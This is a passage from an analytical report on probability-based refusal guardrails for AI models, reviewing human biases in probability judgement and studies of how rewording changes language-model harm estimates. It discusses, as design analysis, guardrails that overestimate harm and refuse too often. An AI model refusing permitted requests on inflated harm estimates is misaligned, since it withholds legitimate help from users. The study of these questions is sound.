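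Releases that are acceptable one at a time may not be acceptable together. A thousand independent releases, each with a 0.0001 chance of causing a death, have about a 9.5 percent chance of causing at least one. The 2026 design therefore has a separate condition on the total increase in log-odds over a whole deployment. One suggestion in the design is that designers could divide a risk budget among the releases. If they counted only clipped increases against that budget, these thousand releases would use none of it.

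The 2025 plan is more cautious when the scenario in a question is itself almost impossible. Estimates that assume such a scenario become unreliable, so Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail could reject the question, especially if harm could result.

### Can designers just retune the threshold?

A refusal threshold has no meaning without a definition of harm. If a company promised to withhold any answer with more than a 1 percent risk of harm but did not define harm, readers would learn little about which answers it withholds. The company could withhold far fewer answers by narrowing its definition while keeping the threshold at 1 percent.

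Designers can choose a new threshold whenever they change the definition of harm. Under the absolute rule, this can keep every decision the same if the severity share is the same for every request. For example, if one injury in eight is always serious, a threshold of 0.125 percent for "serious injury" produces the same decisions as a threshold of 1 percent for "injury". Even when the share varies, a new threshold can restore the overall refusal rate, which may be enough for a company mainly worried that its assistant refuses too often.

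Rescaling the threshold can't generally restore the individual decisions. Suppose the old rule withheld answers at a 4 percent probability of injury. In the 2023 road data, 23.7 percent of injuries were fatal or serious, so the equivalent threshold for death or serious injury is about 0.95 percent. Suppose also that one invented request carries a 5 percent injury risk for a car occupant and another a 3 percent injury risk for a motorcyclist. The old rule withheld the first answer and released the second. Using the separate shares for car occupants and motorcyclists, the probability of death or serious injury is 0.86 percent for the first request and 1.40 percent for the second, so both decisions reverse. No other threshold would restore them, because it would have to block 0.86 percent while allowing 1.40 percent.

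A designer who changed the word because motorcycle crashes tend to be worse may want exactly this result. But the new threshold is then part of a new policy, and matching the old refusal rate isn't enough to justify it.

Under the relative rule, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.18 would make the guardrail withhold the gutter answer when harm is defined as "injury". It would also withhold any answer that raised the homeowner's injury risk from 1.0 to 1.2 percent through bruises alone. The predictor gives the same two probabilities in both cases, so no threshold based on them can distinguish a rise in bruises from a rise in broken necks.

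Retuning also requires evidence about where the threshold should be, which is scarce for catastrophes. Designers can ask people which answers the system should withhold, but this doesn't show whether the predictor's probabilities are right. The best threshold also depends on how the guardrail estimates harm. In the 2024 simulation by Bengio and colleagues, the most cautious guardrails tended to overestimate harm, so even the higher thresholds were too strict for them. A threshold of 0.1 was too permissive for the guardrail that knew the true probabilities. Designers would therefore have to retune after changing the estimation method, even if they didn't change the harm predicate.

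All of this assumes that a new wording changes the estimate only by changing which event is being estimated. If the wording also changes how the predictor judges the same event, by different amounts for different requests, a single new threshold can't correct the error.

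## How description changes human probability judgements

People often give an event a different probability when its description changes, and they sometimes give a narrower event a higher probability than the broader event that contains it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known experiments on this. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in British Columbia to estimate the probability of a disaster happening the following year. For half the students, the disaster was a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. For the other half, it was an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people.

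The average estimate was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the flood caused by an earthquake. The first estimate should have been higher under the containment rule, since a flood can also come from a hurricane or a burst dam.

Professional forecasters made the same error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman gave similar questions to 115 participants, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. Again, different people saw the short and long versions. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.

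| Event in 1983 | Possible cause added in the longer version | Short version | Longer version | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| Complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations (forecasters) | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 1.21 |
| 30 percent fall in US oil consumption (forecasters) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 0.49 |

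These differences understate the effect of the wording, because a coherent estimate for the longer version would have been lower than the estimate for the short one. If the students believed that a quarter of such floods would come from a Californian earthquake, they should have estimated about 0.55 percent for the earthquake flood. Their estimate of 3.1 percent was more than five times that.

If a guardrail used the students' averages and a refusal threshold of 3 percent, it would withhold an answer when its definition of harm mentioned the earthquake and release the same answer when the definition covered every flood. This could not happen under an absolute threshold if the estimates were coherent.

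### Why an added cause raises the estimate

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that an easier question influences people's estimates without their intending it. People readily see that a Soviet invasion of Poland would have made a break in diplomatic relations quite likely, and this conditional probability raises their estimate of the chance that both events happen. Mentioning the earthquake also reminds people of a cause of flooding they may not have considered.

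A simpler experiment isolates the role of memory. One group of students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and another group estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. When students had a minute to list examples, they came up with an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing" and 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter. It's easier to search memory for an ending than for a letter in sixth place.

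Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a physical cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a secretive importer who had once been convicted of smuggling and was now under police investigation. The students ranked four possible findings of the investigation by probability. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed one of his employees, and 23 percent of that group ranked this as more probable than that he was a drug addict. The other group's list added that he had killed the employee to stop them talking to the police, and 50 percent of that group ranked the killing above drug addiction. Adding the motive can only reduce the probability, because it excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence.

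According to Tversky and Kahneman, mentioning a motive tends to raise people's estimate of an act's probability when the motive is a reasonable explanation for the act, is fairly likely in itself and wouldn't occur to people unprompted. Many details that a designer might add to a harm predicate meet these conditions. For example, "the user poisons a relative to inherit a house" is narrower than "the user poisons a relative", but more convincing as a story.

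### Two groups or one person

Each student in the flood experiment saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. The evidence is a difference between the groups' estimates. If the groups are otherwise similar, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the wording, but it doesn't show that any particular student would have rated the earthquake flood as more probable than the flood alone after seeing both.

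A *within-person* comparison, in which the same person judges both descriptions, can show this. It also gives people a chance to notice the connection and correct themselves. Tversky and Kahneman were surprised by how little this helped.

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example is Linda, a fictional woman of 31 who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging "A and B" more probable than A is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

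The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer could be sensible. The same misunderstanding could easily arise with harms. Someone who sees "injured" next to "seriously injured" may take "injured" to mean slightly injured, much as British road statistics put each casualty in only one category.

To test this explanation, Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate how likely each statement was on a scale from 1 to 9, a task that makes sense even when one event includes the other. The average ratings were 3.5 for the bank teller and 5.6 for the feminist bank teller, and 82 percent of people rated the second higher. In another version, the broader statement was that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, which makes the misreading much less likely. The error became less common but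 didn't disappear.

The table gives results from several within-person tests in the 1983 paper.

| Test | People | Share who put the narrower event first |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, choice of the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
| Linda, ratings with "whether or not" | 75 students | 57% |
| Linda, choice of which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Linda, ratings by people with training in statistics | 64 graduate students | 36% |
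| Patients' symptoms | 103 hospital doctors | 91%, averaged over five cases |
| Tennis champion Björn Borg loses the first set, or loses it but wins the match | 93 people | 72% |
| A man has had a heart attack, or has had one and is over 55 | 115 students | 58% |

Ignorance of the subject is an unlikely explanation for the doctors' result. One case concerned a woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition and partial paralysis is not, but doctors generally judged the two together more likely than paralysis. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that each symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they hadn't.

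Offering money didn't remove the error either. In a game with a die that had four green faces and two red ones, students could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green at the start, which made it less likely to appear but more typical of the die in appearance. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence. The experimenters never used the word "probability", so the students can't have made the error by misunderstanding that word.

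Some of the errors may come from how people interpret the question. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this may have happened in an earlier study, in which most people thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. "Teacher" can suggest somebody in a classroom, just as "animal" often doesn't bring insects to mind. Tversky and Kahneman use the word "fallacy" only for errors that people recognise as errors after an explanation. When they confronted 24 doctors with their own answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended the answers.

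### Which extra words cause trouble

The error depends on what the extra words add. When Tversky and Kahneman left out Linda's history and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone rated the combination less likely than either of its parts. In the heart attack question, they replaced the man's own age with the age of an unrelated man. This didn't change the probability of either fact, but the share of people who made the error fell from 58 to 29 percent, because another man's age doesn't help explain a heart attack.

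A question about a student runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds is especially relevant to severity. Of the 96 students who answered it, 76 percent ranked a very fast second half together with a mile under 4:00 as more likely than at least one of those two events alone. But none ranked a time under 4:00 as more likely than a time under 4:06.

Changing "injured" to "seriously injured" is more like lowering a mile-time cutoff from 4:06 to 4:00 than like adding an earthquake to a flood. Both terms are on the same scale, and fairly obviously fewer accidents reach the higher point. People may therefore handle a severity adjective well, at least when they see both versions. Changing "crime" to "violent crime" is more likely to mislead them. If a request comes from an angry man who has just bought a knife, "violent" fits him as "feminist" fits Linda, and it could raise the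 estimate above the one for crime in general. Tversky and Kahneman found something similar for a policeman described as prone to violence. People ranked it more likely that he was involved in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect than that he was involved in the heroin trade.

The runner question tested only the order of the estimates, not the size of the gap between them. A judge who estimates a 4 percent chance of injury and a 3.9 percent chance of serious injury follows the containment rule but is still badly wrong if only one injury in eight is serious.

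### Two descriptions of one event

The flood and Linda results so far compare a broad event with a narrower one that it includes. Two of the statements about Linda allow a direct test of description dependence because they describe the same event in different words. The statement that Linda is a bank teller and the statement that she is a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist are true in exactly the same cases, so they should have the same probability.

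Tversky and Kahneman gave each of the three statements to a separate group, which rated its probability on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for "bank teller" with the "whether or not" clause, and 4.5 for "feminist bank teller". Mentioning feminism raised the rating even in the clause that leaves the event unchanged.

Engineers looking for the causes of a breakdown face the same problem when they decide how much detail to include. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied *fault trees*, branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail. Their diagrams showed reasons a car might not start, with a catch-all branch for everything not named. If a diagram leaves out the battery, the probability of the catch-all branch should rise by the probability of a battery failure. People raised it by far too little, so separate groups who saw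 different trees gave different estimates for the same cars.

### Support theory

The main explanation for these effects is support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). Ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities to events. Support theory is a description of how people judge, and it assigns probabilities to *descriptions* of events. Each description has some amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for the judged probability that A is true rather than B, when exactly one of them must be:

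P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, and s(B) is the support for the alternative. Support may come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression of how well Linda matches a stereotype.

Suppose a judge estimates the probability that the man with the chainsaw will be injured. In invented units, the support is 4 for "he is injured" and 96 for "he is not injured", so the judged probability is 4 percent. The harm is then reworded as "he is cut by the saw, hit by a branch, hurt in a fall or injured in some other way". The event is the same, but the list reminds the judge of falls and makes the branch more vivid. If this raises the support for injury to 6, the judged probability becomes 6/(6 + 96), about 5.9 percent.

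Replacing a general description with a list of this kind is called *unpacking*. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If reading that the man might "finish safely, give up halfway or hire a professional" raises the support for this outcome from 96 to 120, the probability of injury falls to about 3.2 percent.

The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in 1997 to separate two steps. Koehler and colleagues illustrate them with homicide, which they divide into homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger:

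s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

Under the first inequality, naming the possibilities leaves the support the same or raises it. Under the second, judging each possibility separately can raise the total further. Koehler and colleagues attribute the increase to memory and attention, because a list reminds people of things they would have forgotten and makes them think harder about things they already knew.

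The inequalities limit how much support the general description can have, but they don't require it to have more support than each of its parts. The support for "flood" can therefore be smaller than the support for "flood caused by an earthquake", as the students' answers suggest. Support theory allows this but doesn't predict when it will happen. Predicting that requires an account of what comes to mind, such as Tversky and Kahneman's.

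In log-odds, the formula becomes ln s(A) − ln s(B), so a rewording that increases the support for harm by half adds about 0.41 to the log-odds, whether the harm is rare or common. If a predictor judged as support theory describes, and a rewording multiplied the support for harm by the same factor with and without the answer, the change would cancel under the relative refusal rule but not under the absolute one. With a threshold of 5 percent, the absolute rule would release the chainsaw answer under the short description and withhold it under the list.

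The cancellation is less likely if the answer mentions one of the listed dangers. An answer about ladders already brings falls to mind, so listing falls in the definition may raise the estimated probability of harm only a little when the answer is released, but much more when it is withheld. The answer would then look less harmful under the unpacked definition than under the short one.

### Tests of support theory

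Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff to guess the majors of various college students based only on one course each had taken. All of these college students majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants judged each major separately, and the questions used different names for the students so that the connection between questions wasn't obvious.

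For a given course, the four probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but 108 of the 115 participants gave higher totals. Each total comes from one person's answers, so differences between groups can't explain the excess. When people judge whether Greg majors in political science, they seem to give too little weight to the other three majors, which the question combines into "some other major".

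The totals were also higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was an unusual choice, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the *enhancement effect*. A statistics course is some evidence for all four majors, so each looks plausible when judged alone. Under classical probability the total can't rise, because a higher probability for one major means a lower combined probability for the others.

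They explain this by supposing that people discount the alternatives more heavily when the possibility they are judging has strong support. With four equally supported majors, each would get 25 percent if people gave the other three their full weight. If people gave the other three 80 percent of that weight, each major would get 1/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 29 percent, and the total would be 118 percent. At 60 percent, the total would be 143 percent. The same model also fitted people's judgements of guilt well in another of their experiments, which used suspects in two crime stories.

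If a designer splits one harm into several predicates and adds up the estimates, the total may be too high even if each estimate looks reasonable. Evidence that makes a request look generally suspicious could increase the overestimate.

Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, looked for these effects in experienced lawyers. They ran six studies, with cases that included injury claims, a custody dispute and an antitrust suit. The first three tested whether the probabilities lawyers gave to two opposite outcomes added up to 100 percent, and whether those they gave to several outcomes added up to more. The next two tested whether lawyers judged an outcome more likely when it was described in more detail. The lawyers' judgements showed the biases that support theory predicts.

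The sixth study is the most relevant to a refusal rule because it concerned a decision. Lawyers considered whether a client should accept a settlement offer. With the same case and the same offer, they were more inclined to reject it after reading a detailed account of the ways to win, and to accept it after reading a detailed account of the ways to lose. A guardrail's choice between releasing and withholding an answer has the same structure.

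Koehler and colleagues also cite studies in which doctors and options traders gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. Professional experience evidently doesn't remove the effect, which matters if designers plan to use experts' estimates to check a predictor.

### When a list lowers the estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise the estimate. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman, Rottenstreich and three others varied how typical the listed cases were. They found that listing typical cases had no effect and listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. Support theory in its existing form doesn't explain either result well, and it rules out the second, because under the theory, naming the possibilities never reduces their support.

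They think this happens because people understand a category mainly through its typical members. Someone who reads "injured while felling a tree" already thinks of the saw and the falling trunk, so listing them adds nothing. If the definition says "injured by wasp stings, heatstroke or in any other way", the reader may think about the wasps and give little thought to the saw, even though it still counts under "any other way".

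Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found another reason for a lower estimate. In six studies, unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of its details easily. A long description is harder to take in, and people apparently treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. The reminders in a list push the estimate up, so the net change depends on which effect is stronger.

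Many written harm policies consist of a general phrase followed by examples. The human evidence suggests that the effect of these examples on probability estimates depends on which dangers they name, so no single correction works for every list. A list of forgotten but plausible dangers will probably raise estimates, a list of obvious ones may have no effect, and a list of odd ones may lower them. Lawyers and policy writers often name the unusual cases because nobody would dispute the usual ones. On Sloman and colleagues' account, this practice is the most likely to lower an estimate.

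### Noise instead of bias

Computer scientist Fintan Costello and mathematical physicist Paul Watts think people may be much better at probability than all this suggests. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), they propose that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors when they consult their memories.

In their model, a person estimates how probable an event is by counting the remembered episodes in which it happened. Each time the person checks an episode, there is a small chance, d, of misreading it, so that an injury counts as no injury or the reverse. If the correct proportion is P, the average estimate is

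P + d − 2dP

These errors raise the average estimate when an event is rare. Suppose 4 episodes in 100 involve an injury and d is 2 percent. The person misses some of the 4 injuries but, on average, misreads more of the 96 other episodes as injuries, so the average estimate is 5.84 percent. For a serious injury with a correct probability of 0.5 percent, the average estimate is 2.48 percent. Random error therefore raises estimates of low probabilities and lowers estimates of high ones, a pattern that psychologists call *conservatism*.

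The effect is large when comparing two harm predicates. In this example, the log-odds should drop by about 2.1 from "injured" to "seriously injured", but the log-odds of the average estimates drop by only about 0.9. The effect on the relative rule is even larger. In the gutter example, the answer doubled the probability of a serious injury from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. With d at 2 percent, the average estimates would be about 2.10 and 2.19 percent, and the rise in log-odds would shrink from 0.69 to 0.05.

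The same formula explains why separate estimates add up to too much. Each estimate includes its own error, so if someone divides an event into n exclusive parts, the sum exceeds the estimate for the whole event by (n − 1)d on average. This happens even without reminders or vivid detail. For an event and its opposite, the upward and downward errors cancel, and the two average estimates add up to 100 percent. People's answers show this pattern, and support theory also implies it, since s(A) and s(B) divide the total between them.

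Costello and Watts look for evidence in combinations of estimates from which the errors should vanish. One of them is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

which always equals zero in probability theory. In their model, each term carries the same basic error d. Two of the errors are added and two subtracted, so the average for people's estimates should be zero as well, even though all four estimates are biased. In two experiments, combinations of this kind came out strikingly close to the values that probability theory requires. They argue that this is hard to explain if people rely on rules of thumb, because separate biases in four judgements would have to balance exactly.

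This is a good argument against the idea that human probability judgement is just a collection of unrelated tricks, but it doesn't rule out description dependence. The model assumes that an event has one proportion and one error rate, however it is described. Two descriptions of the same event should therefore get the same average estimate, and the ratings of 3.3 and 3.9 for Linda the bank teller should differ only by chance.

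The flood results are a problem for the same reason. Costello and Watts offer their model as an explanation of the conjunction fallacy, and random error can make one person's estimate for the narrower event higher. This should happen nearly half the time if the two correct probabilities are almost equal. But as long as the error rate is the same for every event and below one half, the formula keeps average estimates in the right order. It can't produce a higher average for the earthquake flood than for a flood from any cause, or lead 85 percent of people to commit the fallacy in the Linda problem. A higher error rate for "and" statements would help, since more error pushes low probabilities further up, but that is an extra assumption.

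The enhancement effect is also hard to explain with a fixed error rate. For any four majors that cover every possibility, the estimates should total 100 percent plus 2d on average, whichever course the student took, but Koehler and colleagues found that the total depended on the course. Costello and Watts could reply that their model covers only simple probabilities, and the probability of a major given a course is conditional. That reply would also count against applying the model to guardrails, because the probability of harm in a particular context is conditional too.

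| Judgements compared | Support theory | Noise with one error rate | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | Sum to 100% | Sum to 100% on average | Sum to about 100% |
| Four exclusive outcomes that cover every case | Sum to 100% or more | Sum to 100% plus 2d | Usually sum to more, by an amount that varies with the evidence |
| A short and an unpacked description of one event | Unpacked the same or higher | No difference on average | Unpacked often higher, but sometimes the same or lower |
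| A broad event and a narrower one, in separate groups | Either may be higher | Broad event higher on average | Narrower event sometimes higher |
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | No fixed value | Zero on average | Close to zero in Costello and Watts' data |

Neither theory fits every row. People may well make random errors of the kind Costello and Watts describe and also think of different things when they read different words. But the two explanations call for different remedies. Averaging many estimates under one wording makes the result steadier but leaves any effect of the wording in place. It also doesn't remove the upward bias in estimates for rare events in Costello and Watts' model, because the average estimate is itself biased.

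### Forecasts of harm from AI

Most of these experiments tested students, or asked about invented people or events a year away. AI researchers have answered differently worded questions about much larger harms, but no one can use records of what happened to choose between those answers.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, gave random subsets of respondents different versions of a question about whether AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. One version covered such outcomes from advances in AI in general, and another covered only those caused by people being unable to control advanced AI systems. The median estimate was higher for the version with the narrower cause.

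Taken literally, extinction from uncontrollable AI is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. It excludes, for example, a war in which people deliberately use AI weapons that work as intended. The result therefore resembles the earthquake and flood example. Some respondents may not have been thinking about loss of control, which is a plausible cause, and reading about it may make extinction seem a natural consequence. Respondents could also have drifted towards estimating how likely extinction would be *if* people lost control.

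The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show that any researcher holds contradictory beliefs. People also tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next and make the effect look larger than it is. Some respondents may have read "AI advances causing extinction" as covering only harm that AI does directly, in which case one question doesn't fully contain the other, even though the wording suggests it does. Asking the same people both questions, and then what they took each to include, would help distinguish these possibilities.

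The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found a change in the opposite direction when it brought together forecasters who were sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI and others who were concerned about it to examine why they disagreed. The sceptics thought extinction from AI this century very unlikely, but their estimates rose greatly when the question covered a broader class of bad outcomes for humanity.

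Here the same people answered both questions, and their answers are in the order the containment rule requires. The sceptics and the worried forecasters may have disagreed less about AI in general than their extinction estimates implied, since someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction can still expect it to do a great deal of damage.

The size of the rise is hard to interpret, however, because the broader question also covered a much longer period. Even if the outcomes covered stay the same, a period ten times as long makes a rare event with a constant yearly risk about ten times as likely. This adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than the difference between "injured" and "seriously injured" in the chainsaw example. To separate the effect of the longer period from that of the broader definition, the institute would need estimates for both extinction and the broader class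 of outcomes over each period.

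## How rewording an event changes a language model's probability

Language models, like people, can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. It gave 3 percent. When they asked in a separate conversation whether the death toll from the conflict would reach four figures before 2027, it gave 10 percent. A guardrail that used these estimates with a refusal threshold of 5 percent would release an answer under the first wording and withhold it under the second.

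The gap is about 1.3 in log-odds, more than half the drop from "injured" to "seriously injured" in the chainsaw example. But "four figures" lowered the estimates from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both went from 20 percent for "at least 1,000 deaths" to 10 percent. A correction that suited Gemini would make the error larger for these two models.

### Instructions and events

A question that asks a language model for a probability includes instructions about the model's role and answer format, context describing the situation, and the event whose probability the model should estimate. A harm predicate is an event, so the most relevant experiments change only the wording of the event.

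Designers can use the same instructions for every request and every definition of harm. The instructions affect the estimates, so a refusal threshold chosen under one set of instructions may not suit another. But if the instructions stay fixed, they can't be the reason "injured" and "seriously injured" get different estimates.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models about everyday uncertainties, such as whether a student will pass an exam. They also gave some of the models shorter or longer instructions, which didn't change the direction of the bias they were measuring. Changing the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend" moved the results by less than 2 percentage points. Telling OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic, and asking it to correct for this, had a larger effect, lowering its average estimate from 49.5 to 46.0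 percent.

Asking for a different kind of answer matters much more. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. GPT-5.4's two ratings added up to about 63 on average, while its probabilities for success and failure in the main experiment added up to about 110. Recommendations can reasonably total less than 100, because one can dislike both options. A guardrail designer therefore can't treat "should the assistant answer this?" as another way of asking "how likely is harm?"

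An estimate should change when the context adds relevant information, such as a sentence about a founder's experience or a startup's rising costs. Estimates made with a favourable sentence differed from those made with an unfavourable one by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

Irrelevant context can also change a model's probabilities. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that chooses among given options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. They described a shoplifting case and mentioned the total of two dice. Raising the total from 2 to 12 raised the average sentence implied by Jev's probabilities from 6.34 to 6.81 months. Raising it from 3 to 9 lengthened Jev's sentences by only 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months for the legal professionals in the original experiment.

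### Paraphrases

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrasing on a much larger scale in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using models that are now old. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, had GPT-4o paraphrase each one, and used another language model call to check that the two versions matched. The forecaster then answered each version separately. Most models answered 200 pairs from the websites and 300 from the news.

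The researchers measured inconsistency by treating probabilities as betting prices. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 50 percent under one description and 60 percent under another, a trader can bet on the event at the lower price and against it at the higher one, and profit whether or not the event happens. The size of the inconsistency is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

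In the kind of market they use, a trader who moves the price of an event from *a* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't. Against two descriptions with probabilities *a* and *b*, the best strategy is to move both prices to the same *p*, chosen so that the total profit is equal in either case. That guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)))

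V is zero when *a* and *b* are equal. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if V was at least 0.01, which is roughly the value for estimates of 50 and 60 percent. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 56 percent of the paraphrase checks from forecasting websites and 53 percent of those from news articles.

The threshold is lenient for rare harms. Estimates of 4 and 6 percent for two descriptions of a chainsaw injury give a V of about 0.002, which passes easily. If one estimate is 4 percent, the other would have to reach nearly 9 percent for the pair to fail, and if one is 0.5 percent, the other would have to reach nearly 3 percent. A predictor could therefore pass every check of this kind even if a paraphrase moved its estimate across a 1 percent refusal threshold.

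Some leniency is sensible, since a forecaster may answer the same question with 48 percent one time and 50 percent the next. This randomness probably explains some of o1-mini's failures too, because its two answers came from separate runs. To explain all of them, it would have to move estimates near 50 percent by about ten points more than half the time.

Consistency under paraphrase was also only weakly related to accuracy on some questions. Across forecasters, the correlation between paraphrase violations and forecasting error was 0.57 for the website questions but only 0.13 for the news questions. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini about both a question and its paraphrase and merges the two answers. Merging made its answers to paraphrases more consistent but didn't reliably make its forecasts more accurate.

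Merging also doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives 50 percent to a question, 60 percent to its paraphrase, and 70 percent to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Merging each version with the next gives about 55 percent for the first and 65 percent for the second.

Filbry and colleagues used only ten pairs of paraphrases, but they published all of them, so anyone can check whether the two versions describe the same event. In one pair, federal courts "block" restrictions on posting ballots in one version and "strike down" the restrictions in the other. A temporary order can block a rule without striking it down, so striking down is the narrower event. Gemini gave 30 percent for "block" and 35 percent for "strike down", and Gemma gave 60 and 70 percent. These answers are still incoherent because they break the containment rule by giving the narrower event a higher probability, but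 they don't show description dependence.

Dixon (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. His method adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to replies with the same meaning, instead of asking the model to state a number. In his medical illustration, the model might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, then 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt. The total for urgent care is 0.60 both times. A formula fitted to cases with known answers then converts such totals into probabilities of the possible situations.

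This resembles Bengio and colleagues' aim of giving probabilities to events instead of to their descriptions. However, Dixon groups the model's possible replies, and a guardrail would also need to give the same probability when the question is reworded.

Dixon tested two small OpenAI models on 24 scenarios. When he reworded the prompt without changing its information, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8 percent of cases for one model and 100 percent for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the possible situations also left the information unchanged, but it lowered these figures to 70.8 and 81.3 percent.

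In a further test, contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction in at least 95 percent of runs, so the models weren't simply ignoring the prompt. The conversion formula may have contributed to the effect of layout, since Dixon warns that a formula fitted under one presentation may not work under another.

The rewording applied to the whole prompt, so the result isn't direct evidence about changing one phrase in a definition of harm. But it suggests that designers should keep the definition in the same place across versions of a guardrail, because moving it from before the user's request to after the request could change the estimates even if the definition's wording stays the same.

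### Asking about success or failure

A guardrail could ask for the probability that someone is injured, or for the probability that nobody is and subtract it from 100 percent. The two methods should agree. Cho and Koshiyama tested this kind of agreement with 60 scenarios about study, work, business, public policy, health and everyday life. Each model estimated the probability of a good outcome and, in a separate question about the same scenario, the probability that it wouldn't happen. Their measure, called *Skew*, is

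Skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

For example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 percent chance of passing an exam and a 20 percent chance of failing it, so the Skew was 72 − (100 − 20), or −8 points. GPT-5.4's average Skew over all the scenarios was +10.0 points.

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. They call the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), pessimistic.

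Skew can't fully justify those labels. It is the probability of success plus the probability of failure, minus 100, so swapping the two estimates leaves it unchanged. A model that gives 70 percent to success and 40 percent to failure has the same Skew as one that gives 40 percent to success and 70 percent to failure. A positive Skew shows that the two probabilities add up to more than 100 percent, but not which of them is too high. Cho and Koshiyama recognise this for GPT-5.4 mini, which gave both outcomes more than 50 percent on average. The scenarios have no known correct answers against which to check either estimate.

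For a guardrail, the important comparison is between a model's direct estimate of the probability of a bad outcome and the probability implied by its estimate of a good outcome. The table gives both for six models, calculated from averages that Cho and Koshiyama report for a smaller set of runs. The difference between the two columns is the Skew, apart from rounding.

| Model | Probability of failure when asked directly | Probability of failure implied by the success question |
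|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.4% | 50.2% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.9% | 56.6% |

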